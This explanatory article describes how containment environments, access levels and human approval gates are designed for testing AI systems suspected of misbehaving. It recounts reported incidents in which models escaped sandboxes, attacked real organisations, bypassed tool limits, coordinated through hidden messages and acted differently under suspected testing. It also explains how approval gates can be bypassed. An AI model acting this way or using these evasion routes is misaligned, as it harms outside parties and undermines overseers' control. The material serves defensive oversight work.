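# Human approval gates and audit logs in containment environments for AI systems suspected of misbehaving

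## What a containment environment and an escalation gate are

A containment environment is a computing environment that limits what an AI system can reach and change. Researchers use it to run systems that may misbehave or already have. An escalation gate is a point in that environment where a named human must approve before a piece of work can gain access or become riskier. AI developers and the outside firms that test models for them use these environments both before a model's release and after something has gone wrong. The environment's most important record is the audit log, which lists actions, alerts and human decisions. It is kept where the AI system cannot reach it, so that someone who was not present can later work out what the system did and who allowed it.

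### Two uses of containment

Developers often need containment because they have deliberately removed a safeguard. A released model normally runs behind classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. If a classifier interrupts an attempted cyberattack, the tester does not learn whether the model could have completed it, so testers switch the classifiers off. OpenAI gives this reason for running its cybersecurity tests without classifiers in its technical report on a July 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the same reason, but adds that such testing is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The containment has to make up for the missing safeguards, which can make a large difference. OpenAI found that a model's tendency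 to attack infrastructure during one of these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the company's public product.

Testers can remove more or fewer safeguards. The models in Anthropic's account ran without classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. Anyone who approves a test needs to know which kind of model will run.

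The other use of containment is for models already suspected of misbehaving. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that got around its restrictions during limited internal use and posted results on a public site against its instructions. OpenAI paused access, replayed a small set of the earlier cases with new safeguards, and then restored limited access. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI isolated the saved copies of a different family of research models in restricted storage and required a separate decision for each kind of work before they could be used again. In such cases, the researchers already know that the model is capable of the behaviour. To learn why it happened and whether it will happen again, they need conditions close to the original ones.

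### One request, followed through the environment

A model on its own only turns input into output. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness, the surrounding software that gives it context, tools and limits. A tool is anything the agent can call to act, such as a command line, a browser or a package installer. A run is one execution of the model on one task, from start to stop. The sandbox is the isolated computing space where the run's commands execute.

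Suppose a run has to analyse a data file and needs a software package that its sandbox lacks. The model produces reasoning text, called its chain of thought, and then calls the installer. In the research environment that OpenAI used before the incident, each run had its own isolated container, and the installer contacted an internal package mirror, a company service that supplies packages so that containers don't need to contact public sites. If the mirror can supply the package, the run continues and nobody is notified, because the run's access level, the written set of things it may reach or do, already covers the request.

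If the mirror doesn't have the package, the run needs something its access level doesn't allow. In a well-designed environment, the harness then holds the action and sends an approver a request that names the package, its source and the task that needs it. The approver can refuse, or can allow only this package from this source for this run, which is much narrower than granting internet access. If nobody answers, the environment applies a default that someone must have chosen beforehand. For a model suspected of misbehaving, the sensible default is refusal.

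This process adds to two records. The transcript holds the reasoning, tool calls and results captured by the run's own software. The audit log holds the request, the approver's name and the decision. OpenAI (2026), in an account of how it runs its coding agent Codex, explains that a reviewer needs both the actions and their context, because conventional security logs show that a process started or that a program attempted a connection but leave the defender to work out why. Codex can therefore export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and records of whether network access was allowed or denied. A monitor, which is software and often another AI model, reads the run's actions or reasoning as they accumulate. It might raise an alert if the requested package had nothing to do with the data file.

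Egress is any route by which data or requests can leave the environment, including the package mirror. If the mirror can fetch things from outside, every run that can reach it has an indirect outside connection, even if the run has no connection of its own. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in 2026 through this kind of shared service. So a run can't be fully described as having "no internet access" until someone has checked the services around it.

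### How a gate differs from a wall and from a monitor

OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, treats the sandbox and the approval policy as separate controls. The sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. An operator can set each independently. If approvals are set to "never" and the sandbox is on, the boundary still applies and the agent cannot request an exception. Turning the sandbox off as well gives the agent full access without human approval.

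A sandbox wall blocks requests by applying the same rule to all of them, so it cannot distinguish a sensible exception from a dangerous one. A monitor can take context into account, but it acts on conduct that has already begun. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, which may limit the damage, but it does not provide a person's approval for the next step. An escalation gate withholds extra access until a person grants it, and the record shows who granted it.

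Zhou and colleagues list three common patterns of human oversight: approval before an action, review of the results afterwards, and triggers that halt the agent when software detects a sign of risk. Only prior approval is always a gate. Review comes too late if the action can't be undone. A trigger is a gate only for risks that the software recognises before the action executes.

If the designers place the containment boundary well, few actions reach a gate. OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions within the company, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A second AI model reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person can handle three questions in 10,000 actions. But these were ordinary coding tasks, not runs of a suspected model, and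 software made nearly all the decisions. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the reviewing model, describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The swap does leave the sandbox boundary unchanged, but it removes the named human. In a containment environment, an AI reviewer can usefully sort or refuse requests, but the authority to approve them has to stay with a person.

### Two meanings of "escalation"

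"Escalation" has two meanings in this field. In the Codex documentation, OpenAI uses "escalation requests" for an agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, which would widen what the run may do. Security engineers use "privilege escalation" for an intruder gaining such rights without permission. In its incident response plans, OpenAI uses "escalation" for passing a concern to people with the authority to act on it. An escalation gate controls the widening of access. To pass on concerns, a design needs escalation criteria, which are written rules for when a case goes to a human and how fast that person must act.

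Approval gates alone miss conduct that involves no request. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in the package service, using credentials the company had given them for installing packages. No approver would have seen a request, because the agents already had access. Gates that examine one action at a time can also miss a problem OpenAI encountered with its long-running model, where every step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. Someone has to notice the pattern and tell a person who can stop the run.

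Relying on reported concerns alone also fails, because the report arrives after the run has gained its new access, when the damage may already extend beyond the containment environment. Approvers and responders also need each other's information. An approver considering a package request should know that a monitor raised an alert about the same run an hour earlier. Responders should look into a run that repeatedly requests things it has no evident use for, even if the approver refuses every time.

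### Informative tests and safe ones

Malware researchers faced the central difficulty of containment long before AI developers did. Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues described it in *GQ* (2011), after six years of running a "farm" of deliberately infected machines. A malicious program with free use of the internet sends spam and attacks strangers, but a fully isolated one cannot fetch its instructions and will almost surely fail to do what its makers intended. The researchers therefore began by blocking all outside traffic and watching what the program attempted. They then permitted only what they believed safe, as narrowly as possible. For example, they might allow web requests that matched one address pattern rather than all web traffic. After each change, they ran the program again and repeated the process.

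Deng, Shi and Mirkovic (2023), in *Understanding Malware's Network Behaviors using Fantasm*, measured how isolation affects the behavior researchers can observe. They took 2,994 malware samples from a collection they had downloaded in March 2017 and ran each for five minutes, under full containment and under partial containment. For partial containment, they considered whether the program needed a given connection, whether they could fake the reply, and how risky it would be to let the traffic out. Of the 1,737 samples that showed any network activity, 1,354 (78%) opened more connections under partial containment. The number of connections is a crude measure of how much a researcher learns, but it clearly points to researchers learning less under full containment. The other 1,257 samples showed no network activity, but this does not make them harmless, because some may have been waiting for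 a trigger or may communicate too rarely to be observed in five minutes.

In *Safe and Automated Live Malware Experimentation on Public Testbeds*, Alwabel, Shi and colleagues (2023) proposed automatic containment, without a person in the loop, so that even novices could run live malware safely. Automation makes sense for individual connections, since no human can rule on each one. Human approval suits the rarer and larger decision about which kinds of connection a run may have.

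The same trade-off holds for AI systems. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to a test against the risks it introduces. Tight limits can also distort the behaviour under study. One OpenAI agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not download because the environment blocked the internet, so it tried to get out through the package service. By making the task impossible, the restriction led to the kind of probing it was meant to prevent.

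Reproducing a suspected behaviour is even harder. When OpenAI replayed the earlier cases of its long-running model, it cautioned that a replay might not produce the same misaligned action, because of flaws in the reconstructed environment and randomness. A replay without the misaligned action is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed, and the evidence is weaker the more the new environment differs from the original.

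Loose limits shift risk to people who never agreed to it. Deng and colleagues were reassured that they received no complaints in twelve weeks and that their address appeared on none of 203 blacklists. This is some evidence of safety, but outsiders may not have looked for harm. In their malware work, Kreibich and colleagues also assumed that a program could not break out of its virtual machine, which the designer of an environment for a highly capable AI agent cannot assume.

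In 2026, several test runs reached real outside systems. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face. Nine days later, Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Anthropic's runs involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, and both companies believed an internet connection there was closed when it was open. At the time of the disclosure, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

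### The people involved

The requester is the person responsible for a run, who asks for more access and gives the reason. An agent may trigger the request, but a human should sign it. The approver, who must be a different person, grants or refuses it. Everyday coding tools often combine the two roles. A Codex user, for example, both sets the task and approves exceptions to the sandbox, which is reasonable for one's own project. In a containment environment, the requester usually wants the run to finish, so someone else should judge whether finishing is worth the risk.

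A responder receives alerts and can stop a run, often before anyone knows for certain what has happened. The responder should be allowed to stop a run without the approver's agreement, but not to widen access afterwards. The log keeper maintains the audit log, controls who can write to it or delete from it, and should not be someone whose own decisions fill the log.

The later reviewer reconstructs events from the record, sometimes months afterwards. In July 2026 Anthropic's reviewers found incidents dating back to April. Reviewers may also come from outside the company, as when METR and Redwood Research assessed the behaviour of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face incident.

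A small team may have to give one person several of these jobs. This does little harm as long as the requester and approver are different people and nobody keeps the log of their own decisions. Larger organisations tend to have plenty of people but no settled rule about who decides. The changes OpenAI announced after the incident included clarifying who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system and approve its restoration.

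## Setting access levels and checking the boundary before a run

To judge a request for more access, an approver needs a written record of what the run can already reach. The people who build an environment know which connections they opened, but a run can also use whatever those connections lead to. In 2026, several organisations learned only from an incident how far their test environments extended.

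### Listing what a run can reach

It helps to assume that the model will use every route it has. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) makes this assumption about agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. In its threat model, an attacker has full control of the agent's choice of tools, and only controls that would still hold in that case count as guarantees.

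The list starts with everything the run can contact directly. The person making it then records what each entry can contact, and continues until every route ends at something that cannot pass a request along. A package server that downloads missing items on demand can pass requests along, as OpenAI found. So can a cache of items fetched by earlier runs, if a run can make it fetch something new.

The list of what an agent can access should include everything its credentials open, which may be more than the services they were meant for. In Podala Narasimha's design, the servers behind the agent's tools hold the credentials, use them on the agent's behalf and never include them in results, so the agent never sees them and cannot leak them.

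Other runs are easy to overlook when checking the boundary. Two runs may share storage, or use the same sandbox one after the other, so that the second can read what the first left behind. Runs can also communicate without sharing anything inside the organisation. During tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left there, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

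Even an environment with no internet access usually has one outside connection, because the agent has to send text to the model and receive a reply. Podala Narasimha counts this connection among the remaining risks, since it can carry anything the agent has read. The paper's sample network policy also lets an agent look up any host name, although the agent can connect to only a few hosts. A lookup can carry a little information to an outside server, so the list should show where lookups go.

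Each tool's entry in the access list should record what the tool can actually do, which may be more than its description suggests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used outside web services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. The list also has to cover where anything written during the run can end up. In one incident Anthropic disclosed in July, a Claude model published a software package during a test, and 15 real systems that the model had never contacted downloaded and ran it.

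The entries are then sorted by whether staff could undo the effects, whether the route leads outside the organisation, and how much harm a run could do by misusing the route.

| What the run can reach | Can staff undo the effects? | Does it lead outside? | Harm if misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in its own sandbox | Yes, by deleting the sandbox | No | Low |
| A fixed, read-only package library | Yes | No | Low |
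| Storage or a cache shared with other runs | Partly, since another run may already have acted on the contents | Through any run that has outside access | Medium to high |
| A credential valid for several services | Only partly: cancelling it does not reverse its past use | If any of the services does | As high as for the most sensitive service |
| A package server that fetches on demand | Not once a request has left | Yes, indirectly | High |
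| A public website with a form | No | Yes | High |

The worst of the three answers should determine how much approval a route needs. An average would understate the risk of a credential that opens only internal services. Such a credential doesn't lead outside, but it could still cause great harm if one of those services is sensitive.

### An illustrative ladder of access levels

An access ladder groups the sorted list into a few levels. The ladder below is an example, and its time limits illustrate the principle rather than set a standard.

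| Level | The run may reach | Who approves | For how long | Evidence in the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its own sandbox, simulated services and the model | The person who signs the boundary check | Until the model, task or configuration changes | The list of reachable things, boundary test results, proof that the task has a solution |
| 1 | Fixed copies of named packages and data | An approver outside the project | One batch of runs, at most a week | What the run tried to get from the simulated service, proof that the copy cannot fetch anything new |
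| 2 | Named live services inside the organisation, with a credential made for this run | The approver and the service's owner | One run, at most a day | Everything the service can contact, a tested way to undo changes |
| 3 | Named outside sites, through a proxy that inspects each request | The approver and a security lead | One run, at most a few hours | Why a copy will not do, whether the sites accept input, a successful monitor test |
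| 4 | The live internet, with a person watching | A security lead and a senior manager outside the project | One session, ending when the watcher leaves | Why named sites are not enough, a test in which the monitor stopped an out-of-scope action, a plan for contacting outsiders |

Level 0 is close to the default that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets for outside firms running its cyber evaluations. The firm uses a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model's API (the interface through which software sends the model requests), and the API keys stay outside the sandbox.

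Most requests should be resolved at Level 1. If a run needs a missing package, a staff member can download it, scan it and add it to the fixed library without giving the run a new connection. Level 2 needs more care because an internal service may have outside connections of its own. For example, a request for an internal package service that fetches from public sites should meet the conditions of Level 3 or 4, depending on which sites the service can reach.

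The time limits become stricter as the levels rise because people can't stay attentive throughout a long run. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A Level 4 task that outlasts the watcher's shift therefore needs a new watcher and a new approval. Moving a run to a lower level should need no approval.

Podala Narasimha's table of autonomy tiers sorts actions differently, by kind (reading, proposing a change, making a change and deleting) and by setting (development, staging and production). Production is the live system, and staging is a rehearsal copy of it. Reading and proposing are automatic in all three settings, though a person reviews proposed changes to production before they take effect. Making a change is automatic in development, triggers a notice in staging and needs approval in production. Deleting needs approval in development and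 staging, and the system refuses it in production.

Those tiers suit agents that maintain software, where the live system is what needs protection, but they would work badly in a containment environment. An evaluation would probably count as development, the most permissive setting, and the incidents of July 2026 began in evaluations. Allowing reads automatically is also too permissive if reading includes visiting websites, since every visit sends a request to someone else's machine. Podala Narasimha handles that case with separate network rules. Sandboxes for running code typically get no outside access, and a task that needs the internet goes through an inspecting proxy and triggers human approval.

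The flat refusal in production is worth copying. A set of access levels should name a few things that no level allows, such as write access to the audit log, so that approvers don't come under pressure to grant them. The paper reports no measurements of how many attacks its tiers prevent or how much delay they add, so the case for them depends on argument alone.

### A boundary that was open by mistake

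Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model is given a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve secret information. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment had left machines in the exercise connected to the internet.

The July account covered three incidents in six runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, bringing the total to seven runs. Four of the seven used Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target in these runs, it attacked the real company and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real,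 and it continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published the package that ran on 15 outside systems. Early in its reasoning, it had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that everything was simulated. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real. The stop may have been luck, because when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack.

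The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally broke its own target, which made the task impossible, and then tried eight times to exit without success. It kept looking for ways to finish and attacked a third party's machine. A working exit might have ended the run before it caused harm.

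The effect of the false prompt is less certain. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks largely to the models' belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it regretted making such strong claims based on the models' written reasoning. Its researchers had re-run parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 proceeded significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

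An accurate prompt that stated the permitted targets would therefore probably have restrained Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5. Accurate prompts are still worth insisting on, because a false statement about the environment gives the model a ready justification and makes it much harder for investigators to tell a misunderstanding from recklessness.

### The check before the first run

A boundary check starts with ordinary connection tests from inside the environment. The tester tries every route that should be closed, then confirms that each open route leads only to its listed destinations. These tests have to run from every machine the model might use. Anthropic traced the fault to machines that Claude accessed as part of the evaluation, so a test from one starting point might have missed it. If the tester makes a forbidden connection, the monitor should also raise an alert, and a missing alert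 is a second fault.

Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses too, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to get out. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing at length beforehand because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, which may well expose a weakness that a single attempt rarely finds. If the model is already suspected of misbehaving, however, a clean result is weak evidence, since the model might find a weakness and not report it. A human tester or a different model should therefore repeat the test.

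The task needs checking as well as the boundary. Anthropic tells partners to confirm that every challenge can be solved in principle, because agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible. The January incident suggests also having an agent give up during a test, to check that the run actually ends.

The tester then compares the prompt with the results. A sentence such as "You do not have internet access" describes the environment and becomes false if someone changes the relevant setting. Anthropic instead recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the boundary fails, along with the permitted targets, actions and network areas.

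Someone other than the builder should sign off the check and repeat a few of the tests, because builders tend to test for faults they have already thought of. If two organisations share the work, one person from each should sign the same list of what the AI system can reach. The open connection in Anthropic's evaluations came from a misunderstanding between the company and its partner, and a shared list would have given both a chance to notice it. The signature covers only the configuration the signer saw. Anthropic's August rules call for verification before every evaluation, which is practical if a script repeats the connection tests and a person examines any differences.

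Faults of this kind are probably common. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling. A security programme that began in April had already set the company's computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, but Anthropic says the work missed evaluations, especially those in outside firms' environments.

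The company concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It paused its cyber evaluations and moved the high-risk internal ones to stronger isolation. It also added a classifier to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Internet access granted on purpose

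A boundary check would not have prevented what happened at AISI, because the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. In July 2026 it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, on two practice networks, one existing and one new. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures are not reliable as rates, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and later agents picked up what an earlier one had left behind.

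In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The activity began on July 25 and went unnoticed for about three days because the evaluation had no monitor of its own. On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

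The agents had far more access than they needed. Downloading tools requires Level 1 access if staff can predict which tools an agent will need, and Level 3 if they cannot. These agents had the reach of Level 4 with no person watching. AISI says it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. If the approval had lapsed whenever the model changed, someone would have had to reassess the risk.

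AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber exercises. Staff will have to justify internet access, which was previously the default. The institute is also introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and extra checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going out of scope. But other agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed, so fixing the tasks alone would not have been enough.

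For evaluations that may need the internet, Anthropic will work with the outside evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. Level 4 should require this evidence, and the test should cover network traffic as well as the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tried new monitors that review reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

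### Web access outside cyber tests

Anthropic's August rules for partners covered cyber evaluations. The October 9 post described Claude's conduct in evaluations and internal use. Besides getting around limits in its page-fetching tool, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier cyber incidents.

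Web access is hard to treat as read-only because an AI system can use it to submit forms. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. An organisation can tell the police afterwards that such a tip is false, but it cannot unsend it.

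Anthropic responded by reducing access, but accounts differ on how far. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that it reduced live web access for internal evaluations, whereas Ghaffary reports that it restricted some types of internet access during the testing phase of training. In both accounts, the limits now apply beyond cyber exercises. That is sensible because the harm a run can do through a website depends on what the site accepts, and a task with a harmless subject can still lead to a sensitive form.

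According to Ghaffary, US officials also announced that AI companies must notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. A request for Level 3 or 4 access should therefore name the person who would contact affected outsiders after an incident.

### Simulating a service before asking for the real one

A simulated service can often show what a run needs without exposing anyone outside. A simulated package server records every package the run requests, and a simulated website records what the run enters in its forms. The requester can then ask for three named packages instead of internet access, and the approver can see how the run behaved when it had a chance to misuse the service. Malware researchers used a similar method, faking replies to infected machines.

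Simulation also lets researchers study behavior that would be irresponsible to allow on a live network. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where models could earn rewards by cheating. It then placed the model in scenarios based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents, with another AI model simulating the result of every tool call. The model showed a tendency to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

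However, a capable model may notice the simulation and act differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models get better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and staged obstacles as they become more capable. A newer model may therefore see through an environment that seemed realistic to an earlier one, so a stand-in needs a fresh review whenever the model changes.

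There is evidence that models behave worse when they suspect a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing did. Correct and incorrect descriptions changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. OpenAI adds that models with better evaluation scores still tended to do better in real use, so the evaluation was still somewhat useful for comparing models even though it did not accurately predict how often they would misbehave.

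Anthropic met the same difficulty when it rebuilt elements of its own incidents as simulations. In one simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions roughly 30% of the time. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result does not establish what they would do on a real network.

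An approver should give misconduct in a simulated run more weight than good conduct, since a model that behaved well may have recognised the test. Misconduct is a reason to refuse live access even if the model thought the setting was fake, because Mythos 5 also concluded that its setting was fake when it was on the real internet. Whatever the outcome, the record of what the model tried to use during the run lets the approver keep any access narrow.

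A simulation doesn't require a false prompt. The prompt can tell the AI system to use only the package service at a given address, without claiming that the service is live or that everything outside is fake. If an approver later replaces the simulated service with the real one, the instruction still applies.

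## Building a gate that the model cannot open

The run must not be able to open the gate, and an approval must cover only what the approver saw. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) state this as a test in *Approve What, Exactly?*: an approval protects an action only if someone who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and only if the approval commits to exactly the action that executes. They studied everyday agents that send payments, write emails and edit files. The test matters even more in a containment environment, where the model itself may be trying to get past the gate.

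### One request, from the call to the expiry

Suppose run 212 calls the installer for a package that the fixed library lacks. The call goes to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that holds the credentials for outside services and is the run's only route to those services.

The gateway checks the call against its rules. If the call needs approval, the gateway suspends it and saves a snapshot. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business agents, the snapshot holds the tool's name, its parameters, the things those parameters refer to and a risk assessment. The run receives only a reference number and a notice that it has to wait.

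The gateway uses the snapshot to build a page for the approver and delivers it by a route that the run can neither read nor write to. Podala Narasimha would have the page show who made the request, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of what the action would change. The approver grants or refuses the request, and the gateway sends the decision, the approver's name and the time to the audit log.

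If the approver agrees, the gateway issues a permit that allows this call to be executed once in this run and expires after perhaps half an hour. The gateway then executes the call it saved, ignoring any new version the run may send, and marks the permit as used. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, treats a permit as used even if the tool fails. This is sensible because a call reported as failed may already have sent something. A second attempt needs a second approval.

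The design in *Agent-First Tool API* needs two changes for a suspected model. It lets an agent carry on with other work while it waits for approval, which would give a suspected model time to look for a way around the gate. The harness should pause the run instead. The design also returns the approver's reasons with a refusal, and the model would learn from them what approvers look for. The reasons should go in the audit log, and the model should receive only the refusal and a working way to stop.

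### When to ask, and what the answer covers

The gateway requires approval under rules tied to capabilities. For example, "Anything that sends data outside needs approval" covers the installer, the browser, a web form and any tool that a colleague adds next month. A rule that named only the browser would not have applied to OpenAI's agents, which got out through a package service. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes keeping a register of each capability and its risks, with a rule for each risk.

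No register of actions will be complete, so the order of the checks matters. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) have the software first refuse prohibited actions, then allow those known to be low-risk, and send everything else to a person, including actions the designers didn't anticipate.

The rules should also depend on the arguments of each tool call. Podala Narasimha's sample policy requires approval before an agent resizes a live service but forbids shrinking one to zero, although both calls use the same tool. Some rules depend on what happened earlier in the run. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that ordinary authorisation software judges each request separately. It cannot easily stop an agent that read confidential material an hour ago from sending a message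 outside. A containment gateway should therefore keep a history of each run.

The gateway ties each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments, so a "yes" covers only that tool with those arguments. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and for all practical purposes any change to the data produces a different code.

In this example, the hash values are invented:

| Stage | Tool and arguments | Hash begins | Result |
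|---|---|---|---|
| The approver agrees | Fetch package "tablereader", version 2.1, from the public index, for run 212 | 8e41 | The gateway issues a permit for 8e41 |
| The run sends a changed call | Fetch package "tablereader", version 2.2, from the public index, for run 212 | c07d | No permit matches, so nothing executes |

The change could matter even if a person might think it trivial, because staff may have scanned only version 2.1. The gateway doesn't have to assess how much a difference matters, but it does have to write every call in one standard form before calculating the hash. Otherwise, the same arguments in a different order would void the approval. European legal standards for remote payments similarly require the authentication code to be linked to the amount and the payee, and a change to either invalidates the code.

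The hash covers the call's text, but the call may do more than its text suggests. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one scenario, the agent had approval for an exact command to save work to a code repository, where an existing script added another file to each save. The agent ran the command unchanged, and in 9 of 20 runs it saved more than the approval covered. Wang then built a token that tied each approval to the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. The token stopped approvals from passing to another agent or, in the case Wang constructed, to another session. It made no significant difference in the repository scenario, because the command had not changed. The paper is a draft that covers a single product, and Wang built the scenario to expose the gap, so the result does not show how often this happens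 in ordinary use.

In a containment environment, the gateway should therefore carry out the approved action itself, using software that staff control, so that nothing the run left in its sandbox can change what the action does. The request should identify the contents of the item being approved as well as its label. In the package example, it would include a hash of the package file, because a public site could offer a different file under the same version number.

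### Keeping the gate out of the run's reach

**Enforcement outside the model's environment.** Many agent frameworks run the approval step inside the agent's own process. Anything that takes over the process can skip the step, so Kodathala and colleagues count every such gate as one the agent can bypass. Kodathala's earlier system, *aiAuthZ* (2026), makes the decision on a separate host and leaves no secrets on the agent's machine. Podala Narasimha adds a check at the service that receives the call. This check still applies if an agent uses a stolen credential to bypass the gateway.

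**The agent should not be able to reach approval credentials.** If approvers answer "yes" in a chat channel where the agent can also post, the agent can answer for them. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case in which two agents rightly distrusted an email, then checked it by asking the possibly compromised account to confirm its own identity. If an approver's account has no credential yet, whoever registers one first becomes the approver, so staff should register every approver's device before the first run.

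In experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, using a separate device for approvals had no measurable benefit over using a trusted page on the agent's own machine. But their simulated attacker never controlled that machine's display. A suspected model might control the display, so the separate device is still worth having.

The gateway should reject an approval from the account that made the request, because a written policy alone won't stop someone in a hurry. This enforces separation of duties, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes in its catalogue of standard controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). The catalogue also includes least privilege, the principle that nobody should have more access than the job needs.

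For the most dangerous actions, the catalogue offers dual authorisation, which lets an action execute only after two authorised people approve it. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, a copy of the control, gives the purpose as reducing insider risk and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less likely. In a containment environment, two approvals make sense for live internet access, changes to the gateway's rules and adding an approver. An earlier revision of the catalogue, which Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces, also provided for two approvals before anyone moves or deletes audit records. The gateway should send both people the same snapshot and accept only two signatures on the same hash, so that both approve the same action.

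**Limits on time and use.** A permit needs an expiry date because the circumstances that justified it, such as a particular model version or a working monitor, can change. It also needs a use limit so that the action cannot be repeated under the same approval. Kodathala and colleagues found that five of the approval mechanisms they audited executed an approved action twice if someone restored the run to an earlier saved state, because the record of the approval was part of that state. Researchers who study misbehaviour often restore saved states, so the list of used permits has to stay at the gateway, where restoring a run cannot reset it.

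Standing permissions weaken these limits. The researchers' design lets an approver tick "allow similar" to approve later calls in advance, within stated bounds. When they simulated a careless approver, this option raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved the later calls. A gate for a suspected model should leave this option out.

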